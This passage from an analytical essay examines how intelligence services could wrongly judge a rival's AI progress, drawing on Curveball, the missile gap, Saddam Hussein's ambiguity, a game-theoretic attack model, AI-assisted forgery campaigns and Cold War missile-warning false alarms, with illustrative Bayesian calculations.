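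Five senior German intelligence officials told the journalists Drogin and Goetz that they had warned Washington that Curveball never claimed to have made germ weapons or seen anyone else make them. But Powell described a source who had been present during production. The German officials had their own reputations to protect, but if they are right, some of the error arose as the story passed from one intelligence service to another.

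One reason to believe Curveball, according to a CIA memorandum of December 2002, was that American contractors had replicated his factory design and found that it worked. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Milton Leitenberg, an arms control expert, later concluded that the contractors had produced only drawings. Even a working copy would have shown only that such a factory was possible.

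After the invasion, American forces found two trailers. Curveball said from photographs that some of the parts resembled those he had described, and the CIA presented the trailers as proof. The Iraq Survey Group later decided that they were almost certainly for making hydrogen. Curveball's former supervisors said he had lost his job in 1995, and travel records showed he was abroad at the time of the accident he claimed to have witnessed. When CIA officers questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall. They concluded that he had invented his story, probably to win asylum. By then, CIA analysts who wanted the agency to admit its mistake had lost their jobs over it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*.

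It took four years to establish whether one man was telling the truth, and the Americans managed it only after occupying his country. A government that feared an intelligence recursion would have months at most to check a similar claim.

### Three recordings

Powell also played recordings of three conversations between Iraqi officers. An intercept seems more trustworthy than a defector because the speakers don't know that anyone is listening and want nothing from the listener, but they also have no reason to explain what they mean.

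In the first recording, made the day before UN inspections resumed in November 2002, a colonel admits to a worried general that he has a "modified vehicle" and assures him that everything else is gone. Powell took this as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Powell's case for war*, a listener could not tell whether the vehicle was banned.

The second recording dates from 30 January 2003. An officer at headquarters tells one in the field to check scrap areas for "forbidden ammo". Two weeks earlier the inspectors had found 12 empty chemical warheads, and Iraq had promised to look for more, so an honest search would sound roughly like this. In Powell's version, the officer ordered his colleague to "clean out" the areas. The Lawrence Journal-World called that version more incriminating than the recording. The officer did also want the message destroyed,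 which looks bad, but a man afraid of seeming to admit that he had forbidden shells might give the same order.

In the third recording, one commander tells another to remove the words "nerve agents" from the wireless instructions. Powell then spoke as if he were the first commander, telling his colleague to stop mentioning the weapons because somebody was listening, a motive that was not in the recording.

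Kevin Woods, James Lacey and Williamson Murray concluded instead, in Foreign Affairs' *Saddam's Delusions* (2006), that the order reflected an attempt to make sure Iraq was complying with the UN. Their research drew on interviews with dozens of captured Iraqi leaders and hundreds of thousands of official documents, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' announcement of the article. Captured leaders have reason to claim innocence, but the searches after the war support their account, because searchers found only a few old chemical weapons from before 1991.

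American analysts had an intercepted recording of an Iraqi order to delete the words "nerve agents" from the army's instructions. An army hiding nerve agents would have reason to give that order, but so would an army that had none left and expected inspectors to read its files. If the order was 60% likely in the first case and 40% likely in the second, hearing it should have raised a 50% suspicion to only 60%. The analysts interpreted the order in light of ten years of Iraqi lies, which was reasonable, but they counted the same evidence twice because those lies had already made them suspicious.

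An intercepted message can be genuine and clear but still false. *The Iraqi Perspectives Project*, the study behind the Foreign Affairs article, includes the account of a retired admiral whom the regime sent to advise on the defence of southern Iraq in March 2003. Party leaders in the city of As-Samawa told him that they had 120,000 fighters before the bombing began and 30,000 left. When he went to look, he could not find even 3,000. If Americans had intercepted the party leaders' figure, they would have had a genuine report from responsible officials that overstated the force more than tenfold.

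Managers in AI laboratories exaggerate too. A team leader who wants 10,000 more chips will describe last month's experiment as favourably as possible. A foreign intelligence service that intercepts the request will learn what the team leader wanted the company's executives to believe, which may overstate the experiment's results.

### When the source is sincere

Curveball lied, but an AI researcher could cause a false alarm while telling the truth. For example, an engineer at an American company might tell a Chinese intelligence officer that the newest model's score on an internal test of research skill has jumped from 40% to 80% in a month. The engineer has seen both scores. But few people in a large company see much beyond their own team's work, so the engineer may not know that another team had trained the model on similar problems, or that the testers had given it ten times as long to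 work on each one.

The British inquiry found the same limitation in weapons programmes and traced some bad reports to it. Handlers had asked reliable agents about matters well outside their usual knowledge, and the agents had passed on what they heard from others. A chip engineer asked by a spy about training methods would probably do the same. The inquiry also found that officers had trusted untried agents more than usual because sources on Iraq were scarce and the demand for intelligence was urgent. The Soviet RYaN programme of the 1980s put similar pressure on officers abroad, who were told to look for signs of a nuclear attack.

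Reports can also lose context as they are passed on. The British dossier said that Iraq could use some chemical and biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. The original report was vague and probably concerned short-range battlefield munitions, for which 45 minutes is unremarkable, but some newspapers took the claim to mean ballistic missiles. A report that AI has made a laboratory "ten times faster" could be misread in the same way. It might refer to writing code, running experiments or the whole of research, and only the last would suggest a breakthrough.

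Few of the officers who collect such reports could ask the right questions. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article in the CIA's journal, argues that the agency's case officers, who recruit and question its sources, need basic training in AI. Thomas Mulligan, a former case officer who is now a researcher at RAND, gives his own views in the article. He writes that headquarters can now tell officers what to look for, but an officer who comes across something nobody has asked for will not recognise its value. He wants officers to notice terms such as "recurrent neural networks", a design that most leading language models have not used for years, so the training would need frequent updates.

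Such training would mainly reduce missed breakthroughs, because officers would notice and report more. To reduce false alarms as well, they would have to ask whether anyone has repeated the result, how large the model was and which decisions people still make themselves. Asking what the source expects to happen next would also help, because analysts can check a specific prediction, such as that the company will cancel its hiring plans within two months.

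Mulligan wants headquarters to supply deeper expertise when a case needs it, but that expertise has to fit the specific technology. During the Second World War, Britain's leading rocket expert looked at pictures of the German V-2 and said it could not be a rocket, because he knew only solid-fuel rockets and the V-2 burned liquid fuel. A specialist in computer vision might misjudge a new method for training language models just as confidently.

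Secrecy can keep a report from the right experts. In September 2002 Britain's Secret Intelligence Service received a report that Iraq was producing chemical and biological weapons. According to *The Report* of Britain's later Iraq Inquiry, the service showed the weapons report to very few people to protect a new source. The technical experts in defence intelligence never saw it, although it played a major part in confirming earlier reports. The service withdrew it in July 2003. A report of an AI breakthrough would be at least as sensitive, and many of the people best able to judge it work for private companies.

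AI researchers' motives for becoming informants can also lead to false alarms. Mulligan points out that many have mixed feelings about their work, and suggests telling those who fear for humanity's survival that only the United States can ensure that AI is developed with care. A Chinese intelligence officer could make the same case for China to an American researcher. This appeal may well recruit people, but a researcher who already believes that disaster is close is more likely than a calmer colleague to see an ambiguous result as the start of it, and to feel obliged to report it before anyone has repeated the experiment.

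The United States and China would probably make different mistakes. If Arnold is right that Chinese firms are harder to penetrate, American analysts may depend on one or two people inside a Chinese laboratory, as they depended on Curveball. Chinese analysts can listen to thousands of talkative employees in California, but they may count ten sincere employees as separate sources when all ten are repeating a rumour that began at one dinner.

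### Rewards and asylum

Scher, who studies how governments could enforce a ban on some AI research, proposes attracting more whistleblowers with secure and anonymous channels, large rewards, and asylum that extends to their families. He models the rewards on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use.

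Rewards would attract false reports as well as true ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 imaginary years with 20 breakthroughs, suppose that without rewards an insider reports 20% of the breakthroughs, and someone falsely reports one in 2% of the other years. Rewards raise these figures to 50% and 10%. Investigators then vet each report, rejecting 90% of the false ones and, by mistake, 20% of the true ones. All these numbers are invented.

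| Programme | True reports | False reports | Chance that a report is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewards, before vetting | 4 | 20 | 17% |
| No rewards, after vetting | 3 | 2 | 62% |
| Rewards, before vetting | 10 | 98 | 9% |
| Rewards, after vetting | 8 | 10 | 45% |

With these numbers, rewards let the state learn of eight breakthroughs instead of three, but each report is less likely to be true. That trade-off is worthwhile if a report only prompts analysts to look harder. If a vetted report is enough to trigger an attack, rewards lead to five more justified attacks and eight more mistaken ones. A government that paid for reports and acted on them without time for vetting would be wrong more than nine times in ten.

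The American scheme for financial whistleblowers limits false claims because it pays nothing until the regulator has collected a penalty. No court would rule on whether a Chinese laboratory had automated its research, so a government would have to test the claim itself before paying, which could take months. Asylum is even harder to delay because a source in danger needs it immediately. The Iraqi defector known as Curveball had strong reason to sound important until he could stay in Germany, and little reason to cooperate after that.

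A government could weaken informants' incentive to report a breakthrough by granting asylum to anyone who proved they had worked in a particular laboratory, whatever they said about it. It could also pay as much for good evidence that a laboratory had made no breakthrough as for evidence that it had. Otherwise it would hear mainly from people with alarming news. The British inquiry noted that the two main agents whose reports held up best had been less alarming about Iraq's weapons than the others.

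Scher's proposals assume an international agreement, so a whistleblower would be reporting a violation that both governments had promised to prevent. Without such an agreement, a Chinese researcher who contacted Washington, or an American who contacted Beijing, would be a spy. That risk would deter some honest people, but it would be much smaller for a fabricator who had already left the country.

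Interviews and lie detectors are not enough to vet a source. Scher notes that the CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for their staff, although scientists have not established that the tests work for screening. Mulligan cites a newer AI system that analysed faces and eye movements and distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, but he expects it to be less accurate in the field. Even a perfect lie detector would not catch a researcher who sincerely but wrongly believed a breakthrough had happened.

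### How AI may change spying

AI also makes lying easier. Curveball persuaded analysts because his story was detailed, consistent and technically sound, and a language model can now produce a story with all three qualities. Mulligan warns that a person with a suitable job title but no real access could use one to invent a career, produce regular reports and forge supporting documents and photographs. He writes that convincing forgeries of that kind have until now required an intelligence agency's help. Language models would be especially useful to a fabricator claiming to work in an AI laboratory, because they are well trained on the field's published papers. Analysts should therefore give less weight to technical detail than they did in 2002 and more to facts that the source could not have generated, such as the exact date of an event that analysts can confirm independently.

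Checking those facts in person is becoming more dangerous. Cameras, face recognition and small drones let a security service follow suspected spies cheaply, and AI can search old recordings for an unusual route or a brief encounter. The same tools could help a service vet its own agents by confirming that they work where they claim to. Mulligan hopes that AI will also screen "walk-ins", strangers who arrive offering secrets, most of whom are deranged, dishonest or sent by the other side. This would save time, but some of the most valuable agents were walk-ins, and if a program turned one away, the service would not know what it had lost.

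Despite all this, Mulligan thinks human sources will become more valuable. He imagines a country that protects its secrets by generating ten fake telephone calls for every real one of interest. Only one in eleven intercepted calls would then be real, but an agent inside could say which ones. The agent might not know what the callers had said, but the intercepts would provide that.

This would be true corroboration, because a faked recording and a mistaken agent have different causes. It would work only if the service had already established that the agent was honest and in a position to know. The Americans never managed to establish this about Curveball before the war. Doing so would take longer than it does now in the setting Mulligan describes, where fabricators are better and surveillance is closer.

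## Deliberate deception

Curveball lied to get asylum, and the engineers and managers in the last section misled people by accident or for their own ends. A government may also set out to mislead a rival's analysts, and so may someone outside both governments. The deceiver's motive largely determines which error the analysts make.

A country that is ahead may hide its progress to avoid an attack, which leads its rival to miss a breakthrough. Arnold, in AI Frontiers, thinks this would be rational for China under MAIM, because China would avoid sabotage and improve its chances of winning the race. An American laboratory would have the same reasons to hide its progress. Arnold adds that MAIM would become less stable if the United States discovered the lie. Hiding progress can also cause false alarms, because a government that has caught its rival concealing one project will suspect that there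 are others.

A country that is behind may cause false alarms by exaggerating its progress to deter an attack or to impress allies and investors. The bluff is safe only if the rival thinks it is too late to intervene. A finished weapon may deter an attack, but one that seems six months from completion gives the rival a reason to attack sooner. Under MAIM, a laggard that pretended to have nearly automated its research would invite sabotage. A company might still bluff to attract investors, and this would be hard to tell from ordinary hype. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, point out that many early claims of revolutionary breakthroughs do not survive independent testing.

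A third party may fabricate evidence to set two rivals against each other. It might be a smaller state that hopes to gain from their quarrel, or a group that wants both countries' AI projects destroyed. This also produces false alarms, possibly in both capitals. A forged memo about a Chinese laboratory could alarm Washington, and Washington's preparations for sabotage could then alarm Beijing. A Chinese denial would not help Washington judge whether the memo was real, because China would deny a genuine one too.

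### What faking does to an alarm

In the earlier example, a signal appears in 90% of years with a breakthrough and 5% of years without one, and the prior probability of a breakthrough is 2%. Suppose that a rival without a breakthrough fakes the signal 20% of the time. The signal then appears in 24% of the years without a breakthrough, which is the 5% in which it would have appeared anyway plus a fifth of the other 95%. The likelihood ratio falls from 18 to 3.75, and the probability of a breakthrough after an alarm falls from 27% to about 7%.

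If a rival with a breakthrough also hides half its signals, the likelihood ratio falls below 2, and analysts learn almost nothing from an alarm.

| What the rival does | Signal appears with a breakthrough | Signal appears without one | Likelihood ratio | Probability after an alarm | Probability after a quiet year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither hides nor fakes | 90% | 5% | 18 | 27% | 0.2% |
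| Hides half its signals | 45% | 5% | 9 | 16% | 1.2% |
| Fakes 20% of the time | 90% | 24% | 3.75 | 7% | 0.3% |
| Does both | 45% | 24% | 1.9 | 4% | 1.5% |

A state can allow for the faking if it knows about it. Otherwise it will go on believing that each alarm has a 27% chance of being right, and it will attack after every alarm because 27% is above the 20% threshold used earlier. Over 1,000 imaginary years it would attack 253 times, and 235 of those attacks would be mistakes. This policy would leave the state 163W worse off, where W is the loss to the state from launching one attack, whereas the same policy left it 23W better off when nobody was faking.

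If the rival faked the signal in only one year in 40, the probability that an alarm reflected a real breakthrough would drop just below 20%, and a well-informed state should stop acting on that signal alone. A rival that expected to make a real breakthrough later could therefore gain by faking a few first, if it survived the reaction to them.

A deceiver has to know which signal to fake or hide, and can learn this from a published trigger. Suppose Washington announced that it would sabotage any Chinese AI research cluster of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents. Beijing could spread its chips over smaller sites, and a forger would know to describe a cluster above that size in the fake documents. Keeping the trigger secret helps only if nobody can guess it, but strategists have discussed the same few red lines in public since 2025, and the proposed China AI Power Report Act lists much of what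 American agencies would have to count.

Complete secrecy would also defeat the purpose of deterrence. A government could announce the conduct it would respond to, such as fully automated AI research, and keep secret what evidence it would accept as proof. But an innocent rival then wouldn't know which of its ordinary activities looked suspicious, so it couldn't avoid them or explain them in advance.

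### The missile gap

The Soviet Union exaggerated its strength twice in the 1950s, and American analysts believed it both times. CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* records that officials later traced the first error, an overestimate of the Soviet bomber force, to a Soviet deception at a 1955 air display. By the usual account, a group of bombers flew past the spectators, circled out of sight and flew past again.

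The second case concerned intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory. The Soviet Union first tested one successfully in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, two months later. For several years afterwards, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev implied that he had large numbers of ICBMs and boasted that his factories were turning them out like sausages. Many Americans came to believe there was a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour.

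Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history published by the CIA, call this a "carefully nurtured deception". It relied heavily on secrecy. Foreigners could not enter most of the Soviet Union, and the secret police dealt harshly with citizens who talked to them. Bird and Bird also blame biased American analysis. The tests were real, so analysts had good evidence that the missile worked but very little about how many the Soviets had.

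In late 1957 the CIA projected that the Soviet Union would have 100 ICBMs by 1960, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The agency had begun to lower its projections by the time John F. Kennedy made the missile gap a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign.

American U-2 spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956, but they covered only part of it, so the missiles might have been in areas they had not photographed. In April 1960 a study group from several American agencies concluded that the test range at Tyuratam was the only working ICBM site. This contradicted the official estimate, and the argument continued. In August 1960 the first successful Corona satellite brought back pictures of more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together.

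The early Soviet ICBM was enormous and needed a large launch pad with its own railway line, which a satellite could see. By September 1961, pictures from Corona satellites had shown so few pads that the official estimate fell to between 10 and 25 launchers, though the true number was about four. Bird and Bird write that the missile gap had favoured the United States.

Khrushchev's bluff provoked an American arms build-up, though not an attack. According to Bird and Bird, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once after 1957. The real Soviet tests and Sputnik would have caused some of this anyway. *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy*, a RAND study (Horelick and Rush, 1965), describes a Soviet attempt to use strategic weapons for political gain by deceiving the West. If that was the aim, Khrushchev gained a few years of influence but then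 faced a larger American arsenal.

Historians can call this a deception because they can compare what Khrushchev claimed with what he had. Mihalka's *Soviet Strategic Deception, 1955-1981* recommends the same comparison because little direct evidence of Soviet objectives had come to light. This comparison is much harder to make for AI. A missile force needs launch pads, so their absence from a nearly complete set of photographs was strong evidence that Khrushchev did not have the force he claimed. A laboratory with a real data centre could falsely claim to have automated its research, and photographs would not contradict the claim.

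### Saddam Hussein's ambiguity

Iraq secretly destroyed its chemical and biological weapons in the summer of 1991 and closed the programmes soon after, according to *Cheater's Dilemma*, a seminar announcement from Harvard's Belfer Center. Yet Iraqi officials kept acting as if they had something to hide, even after Saddam ordered them in August 1995 to cooperate fully with UN inspectors.

One explanation is that Saddam wanted other countries to remain unsure whether he still had the weapons. *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports that many people in his own ruling circle believed he did. Admitting that he didn't would have weakened him at home and in the Arab world, and he thought it might encourage Iran and Israel to attack. He also expected his regime to survive any war with the United States. After his capture, he told an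 FBI interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the Americans would react.

Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that Iraq's behaviour was less calculated. Its leaders couldn't decide how much to reveal about their past programmes, because both further admissions and continued denial made it unlikely that the UN would lift its sanctions. They also had trouble controlling their own officials. An official who had lied to inspectors for years might well have feared the consequences of telling the truth, even under new orders to do so. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, some of the behaviour that looked like a bluff was the result of confusion.

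American analysts couldn't easily have distinguished either explanation from real concealment. According to Langan Riekhof and Lin, the analysts' 2002 estimate took account of Saddam's past use of such weapons, his earlier deceptions and his obstruction of inspectors. All of this remained true after Iraq destroyed the weapons. Because Iraq destroyed them in secret, it also lost its best chance to prove that they were gone. A country that dismantled a hidden AI cluster without witnesses would have the same difficulty proving it.

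Iraq is weaker evidence about what makes governments attack. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb, 2023) divides historians into those who think the Bush administration invaded mainly out of fear of Iraq's weapons and links to terrorists, and those who think it wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. If the second group is right, a correct estimate of Iraq's weapons might not have prevented the war.

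### A suspect and an attacker

Jelnov and colleagues model this situation as a game between two states. The suspect moves first and in secret. It can build a bomb, refrain, or refrain and open its facilities to prove it. Some regimes have more to lose from opening than others, and a hard-line regime would rather be attacked than open up. The potential attacker doesn't know which kind of regime it faces.

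The attacker's intelligence service then reports either "bomb" or "no bomb". The report is correct with probability α, which is between 50% and 100% and is the same whether or not there is a bomb. Both states know α. Unless the suspect has opened its facilities, the attacker must decide whether to strike.

The suspect's best outcome, worth 1, is to have a bomb and not be attacked. Its worst, worth 0, is to have a bomb that the attacker destroys. Having no bomb is worth v if the attacker leaves the suspect alone and a smaller amount, r, if the attacker strikes. The attacker's best outcome is leaving alone a suspect that has no bomb, followed by destroying a real bomb, then attacking a suspect that has no bomb, and finally leaving a real bomb alone.

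Neither state can settle on a single predictable move. If the attacker always struck, the suspect would not build, and striking would be pointless. If the attacker never struck, the suspect would build. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its strategy, both therefore leave something to chance. How aggressive the attacker is depends on whether α is above or below a critical value:

critical accuracy = (1 − r) / (1 − r + v)

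This applies when the suspect wants a bomb badly enough that v and r add up to less than 1. If α is below the critical value, the attacker always strikes when its service reports a bomb and sometimes strikes when the service reports none. If α is above the critical value, the attacker never strikes after a report of no bomb and sometimes holds back after a report of a bomb.

Worse intelligence makes the attacker bolder because the suspect is more willing to build a bomb when it has a good chance of escaping notice. The attacker knows this and suspects a bomb whatever its analysts report. With very good intelligence, the suspect rarely builds, so a report of a bomb has a substantial chance of being a mistake. The rarity of breakthroughs had the same effect earlier, but here the suspect's own choices determine the prior probability.

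Jelnov and colleagues give an example in which v is 0.15, r is 0.1 and the suspect has a 90% chance of being a hard-line regime. On a scale from 0 to 1, the attacker values destroying a bomb at 0.7 and a mistaken attack at 0.2. The critical accuracy is about 86% in this example. With intelligence that is 80% accurate, the attacker strikes 37.5% of the time even when a hard-line suspect has no bomb and the intelligence service correctly reports this.

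| Outcome | 80% accurate | 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| The suspect builds a bomb | 74% | 6% |
| The attacker strikes | 73% | 9% |
| The attacker strikes and there is no bomb | 8% | 4% |
| The suspect builds a bomb and keeps it | 9% | 1% |
| Share of attacks that are mistaken | 11% | 47% |

In this example, better intelligence makes both kinds of error rarer. But nearly half of the few remaining attacks are mistakes, so even a government with excellent intelligence should doubt its alarms.

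A small improvement in the attacker's intelligence can make a hard-line suspect more likely to build a bomb. Raising the accuracy from 80% to 85% raises the chance of building from 82% to 87%, because the attacker strikes less often after a report of no bomb. Once the accuracy passes 86%, the chance of building drops sharply. Better intelligence never leaves either state worse off overall. Jelnov and colleagues point out that the suspect could even gain by leaking accurate information to the attacker, since it would suffer fewer attacks.

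The model also suggests that a refusal to allow inspections may prove little. When intelligence is good enough, even a regime that would lose little by opening its facilities prefers to keep them closed, because it has little reason to fear an attack. *Confronting an Enemy with Unknown Preferences* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2018) adds a suspect that has no bomb and wants to provoke an attack to win support at home and abroad.

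Inspectors can confirm that a building contains no bomb like the one in the model, but an AI company could hardly prove that it had no secret algorithm. Letting foreigners look for one would expose its trade secrets, so opening up would harm almost any AI laboratory. The model also assumes that an attack always destroys the bomb, and it leaves out retaliation by a nuclear power.

The model's most important assumption here is that the suspect cannot fake or hide signals. If it could, the attacker's intelligence would become less accurate, and accuracy below the critical value makes the attacker bolder. The earlier arithmetic gave the opposite result because it kept the prior at 2%, so less accurate intelligence made each alarm less convincing. The model is the better guide if a rival would pursue a breakthrough only when it expected to escape notice. AI companies already pursue better AI systems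 for commercial reasons, so the quality of foreign intelligence probably affects their decision much less than it affects a state's decision to start a secret bomb programme.

### Forgeries made with AI

Forged evidence has become easier to produce. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian campaign in Latin America that the company named Dark Clark. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the operators had ChatGPT forge documents, which they passed off as leaks, and write the words for audio recordings. Some false claims travelled so far that fact-checkers and officials publicly rejected them.

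One part of the campaign shows how a third party can set two others against each other. The operators said they impersonated a Peruvian education authority and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Polish news report about one event then led a Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The instructions to the schools were false, but at least one event took place, so a journalist who checked would have found the story partly true.

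The operators also ran a research centre whose staff apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (2026) says the centre published more than 60 articles, many of them original research. Another supposed institute, which OpenAI linked to a different Russian operation, listed at least three current or former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American policy organisation. CFR's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that none of them had heard of the institute. With a few such fronts, a deceiver could make a claim about a secret AI project seem to come from several independent experts.

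NPR reports that AI-made fakes were a minority of the work in the Dark Clark campaign, and that the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. Some of those reports exaggerated the campaign's successes or took credit for events the operators had not caused, so they could have misled a foreign service that intercepted them.

The campaign was aimed at the public. Intelligence services are harder to fool because their analysts can examine a document's origin and compare it with secret sources. Still, similar campaigns have already involved AI. OpenAI found operators from China campaigning against the construction of American data centres, and linked others to a network that was probably spreading a false story about stolen ChatGPT user data. It saw no sign that the data centre campaign had changed public opinion.

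These cases can't show how common good forgeries are. OpenAI sees only what people do with its own models, and careless users are easier for it to catch. A state that wanted to forge an AI laboratory's records could run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no company would be watching.

### Why large deceptions are difficult

A forged memo costs almost nothing, but a lie that satellites, customs records and human sources can all check is much harder to keep up. To fake a working 100 MW data centre, a state would have to build the halls, the cooling and the substation, then use enough electricity to keep the cooling under load. At eight cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity alone would cost about $70 million a year. A government could afford that, but it would also need to explain why nobody had sold it the chips and why no researchers worked there.

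More sources help only if the deceiver can't fake them all. In the earlier example, two independent signals raised the probability of a breakthrough to 87%. If the rival fakes one signal 20% of the time and can't fake the other, the probability is still 58%. If it can fake both at once, the probability is only about 8%, hardly more than with one signal alone.

Hiding a project becomes harder for the same reason. A state with a 50% chance of hiding each of five independent traces would hide all five only about 3% of the time.

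Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 supports this argument. Langan Riekhof and Lin cite it as an example of an army disguising its preparations as training exercises. But the United States publicly predicted the invasion. Weeks beforehand, American officials told Reuters that Russia had moved supplies of blood, which an exercise would hardly have needed, towards the border.

Some deceptions succeed with little fabricated evidence. At a 1955 Soviet air display, the same bombers flew past twice, and Khrushchev sustained the illusion of a missile gap for about four years with real tests, secrecy and talk. Other deceptions may need much less time. If a government has committed to responding within weeks, a forgery that analysts would expose in three months lasts long enough.

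A false claim of an AI breakthrough may need no staged evidence, because a large AI company already has the chips, electricity bills and researchers that a real breakthrough would require. A few employees would be best placed to contradict the claim, and the counter-intelligence officers of the company's government would be watching them.

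## False alarms in Cold War missile warning

During the Cold War, a computer test, a faulty chip and sunlight on clouds each set off a false warning of nuclear attack, although nobody was trying to deceive the officers on duty. Those officers had a much easier task than an analyst watching a rival's AI laboratories, because they were looking for one well-understood event, a missile launch, with sensors designed to detect it. Soviet intelligence officers in the RYaN programme were trying to detect a secret decision, which is closer to the AI analyst's task.

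### How the Americans checked a warning

NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that warned of attacks, collected satellite and radar data at its headquarters in Colorado. The satellites detected the heat of a burning rocket motor, and the radars tracked the missile itself a few minutes later. The two methods rely on different physics, so the same thing is unlikely to cause a false alarm in both. NORAD sent its analysis to the Pentagon, to a reserve command post in Maryland, and to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers. All three also received some of the satellite and radar data directly.

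When a reading looked doubtful, the duty officers at the four posts held a "missile display conference" by telephone. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The last stage, a "missile attack conference", would have brought in the president. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), by two senators who investigated the system, gives the number of conferences of each kind.

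| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

The officers therefore held about seven display conferences a day, and 147 of them in 18 months concerned a possible threat. All 147 were false alarms. Nuclear attacks are so rare that almost every alarm is false, even with excellent sensors. The record suggests that the officers judged well, but 147 cases are too few to show that a disaster was very unlikely. If each had carried a 1% chance of a disastrous mistake, the officers would still have had a 23% chance of avoiding one.

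Two of the four threat assessment conferences concerned real objects. On 3 October 1979, a radar on the West Coast reported with "high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile that would land off Oregon. William Odom, military assistant to the president's national security adviser, was on the call. He recorded in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that the officer in charge decided not to raise the alarm further because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit.

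In March 1980 Soviet forces fired several submarine missiles in a training exercise, and the area where one might land included Alaska and the tip of Oregon. According to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980), the conference call ended after five minutes, when the missiles landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

### 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet missile attack. The false warning came from software that simulated an attack to test NORAD's computers and had somehow reached the live displays. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents, corrects that account. NORAD's commander did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused the error, and said that the exact failure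 could not be reproduced. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer but had not received the money.

Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, described the alarm to President Carter in a memorandum included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). Brown wrote that officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that some of the indications did not fit a real attack. The screens showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines alone, but the satellites and radars were working normally and showed none. The officers concluded in less than six minutes that the warning was false. By then air defence fighters were taking off, and the airborne command post from which the president would direct a nuclear war also took off without him.

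Other accounts are more alarming than Brown's. According to the headline of a later National Security Archive collection, the screens showed 1,400 missiles, and after eight minutes NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway". That is hard to reconcile with Brown's six minutes. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces. Brown was responsible for the system and had reason to stress how well it had worked, but he also had access to the records.

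The best-known story about these alarms comes from Robert Gates, later the director of the CIA. He wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone Carter, Odom called a third time and said other warning systems showed no launches. The 2012 collection places these calls in November 1979, but Kimball places them on 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, because that alarm began at about 2:25 a.m. in Washington and came from a fault that filled the screens with 2s and 0s.

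Gates adds that Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to hit back. The duty officers could see from the sensor displays that something was wrong, but until the third call Brzezinski knew only the reported number of missiles.

The alarm also worried the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, who wrote to Carter a few days later that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The United States replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought the reply needlessly insulting. In a memorandum that he may never have sent, he wrote that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

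### The chip of June 1980

NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines were working. It had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In May 1980 a 46-cent computer chip apparently began to fail, and 2s appeared at random among the zeros.

The first false warning, on 28 May 1980, lasted six seconds, and nobody acted on it. The second came early on 3 June, when a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, used declassified accounts that conflict in places to reconstruct what happened next.

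| Minutes after the first false warning | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 3 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected a launch |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon calls a missile display conference |
| 24 | The Pentagon raises it to a threat assessment conference |
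| 26 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
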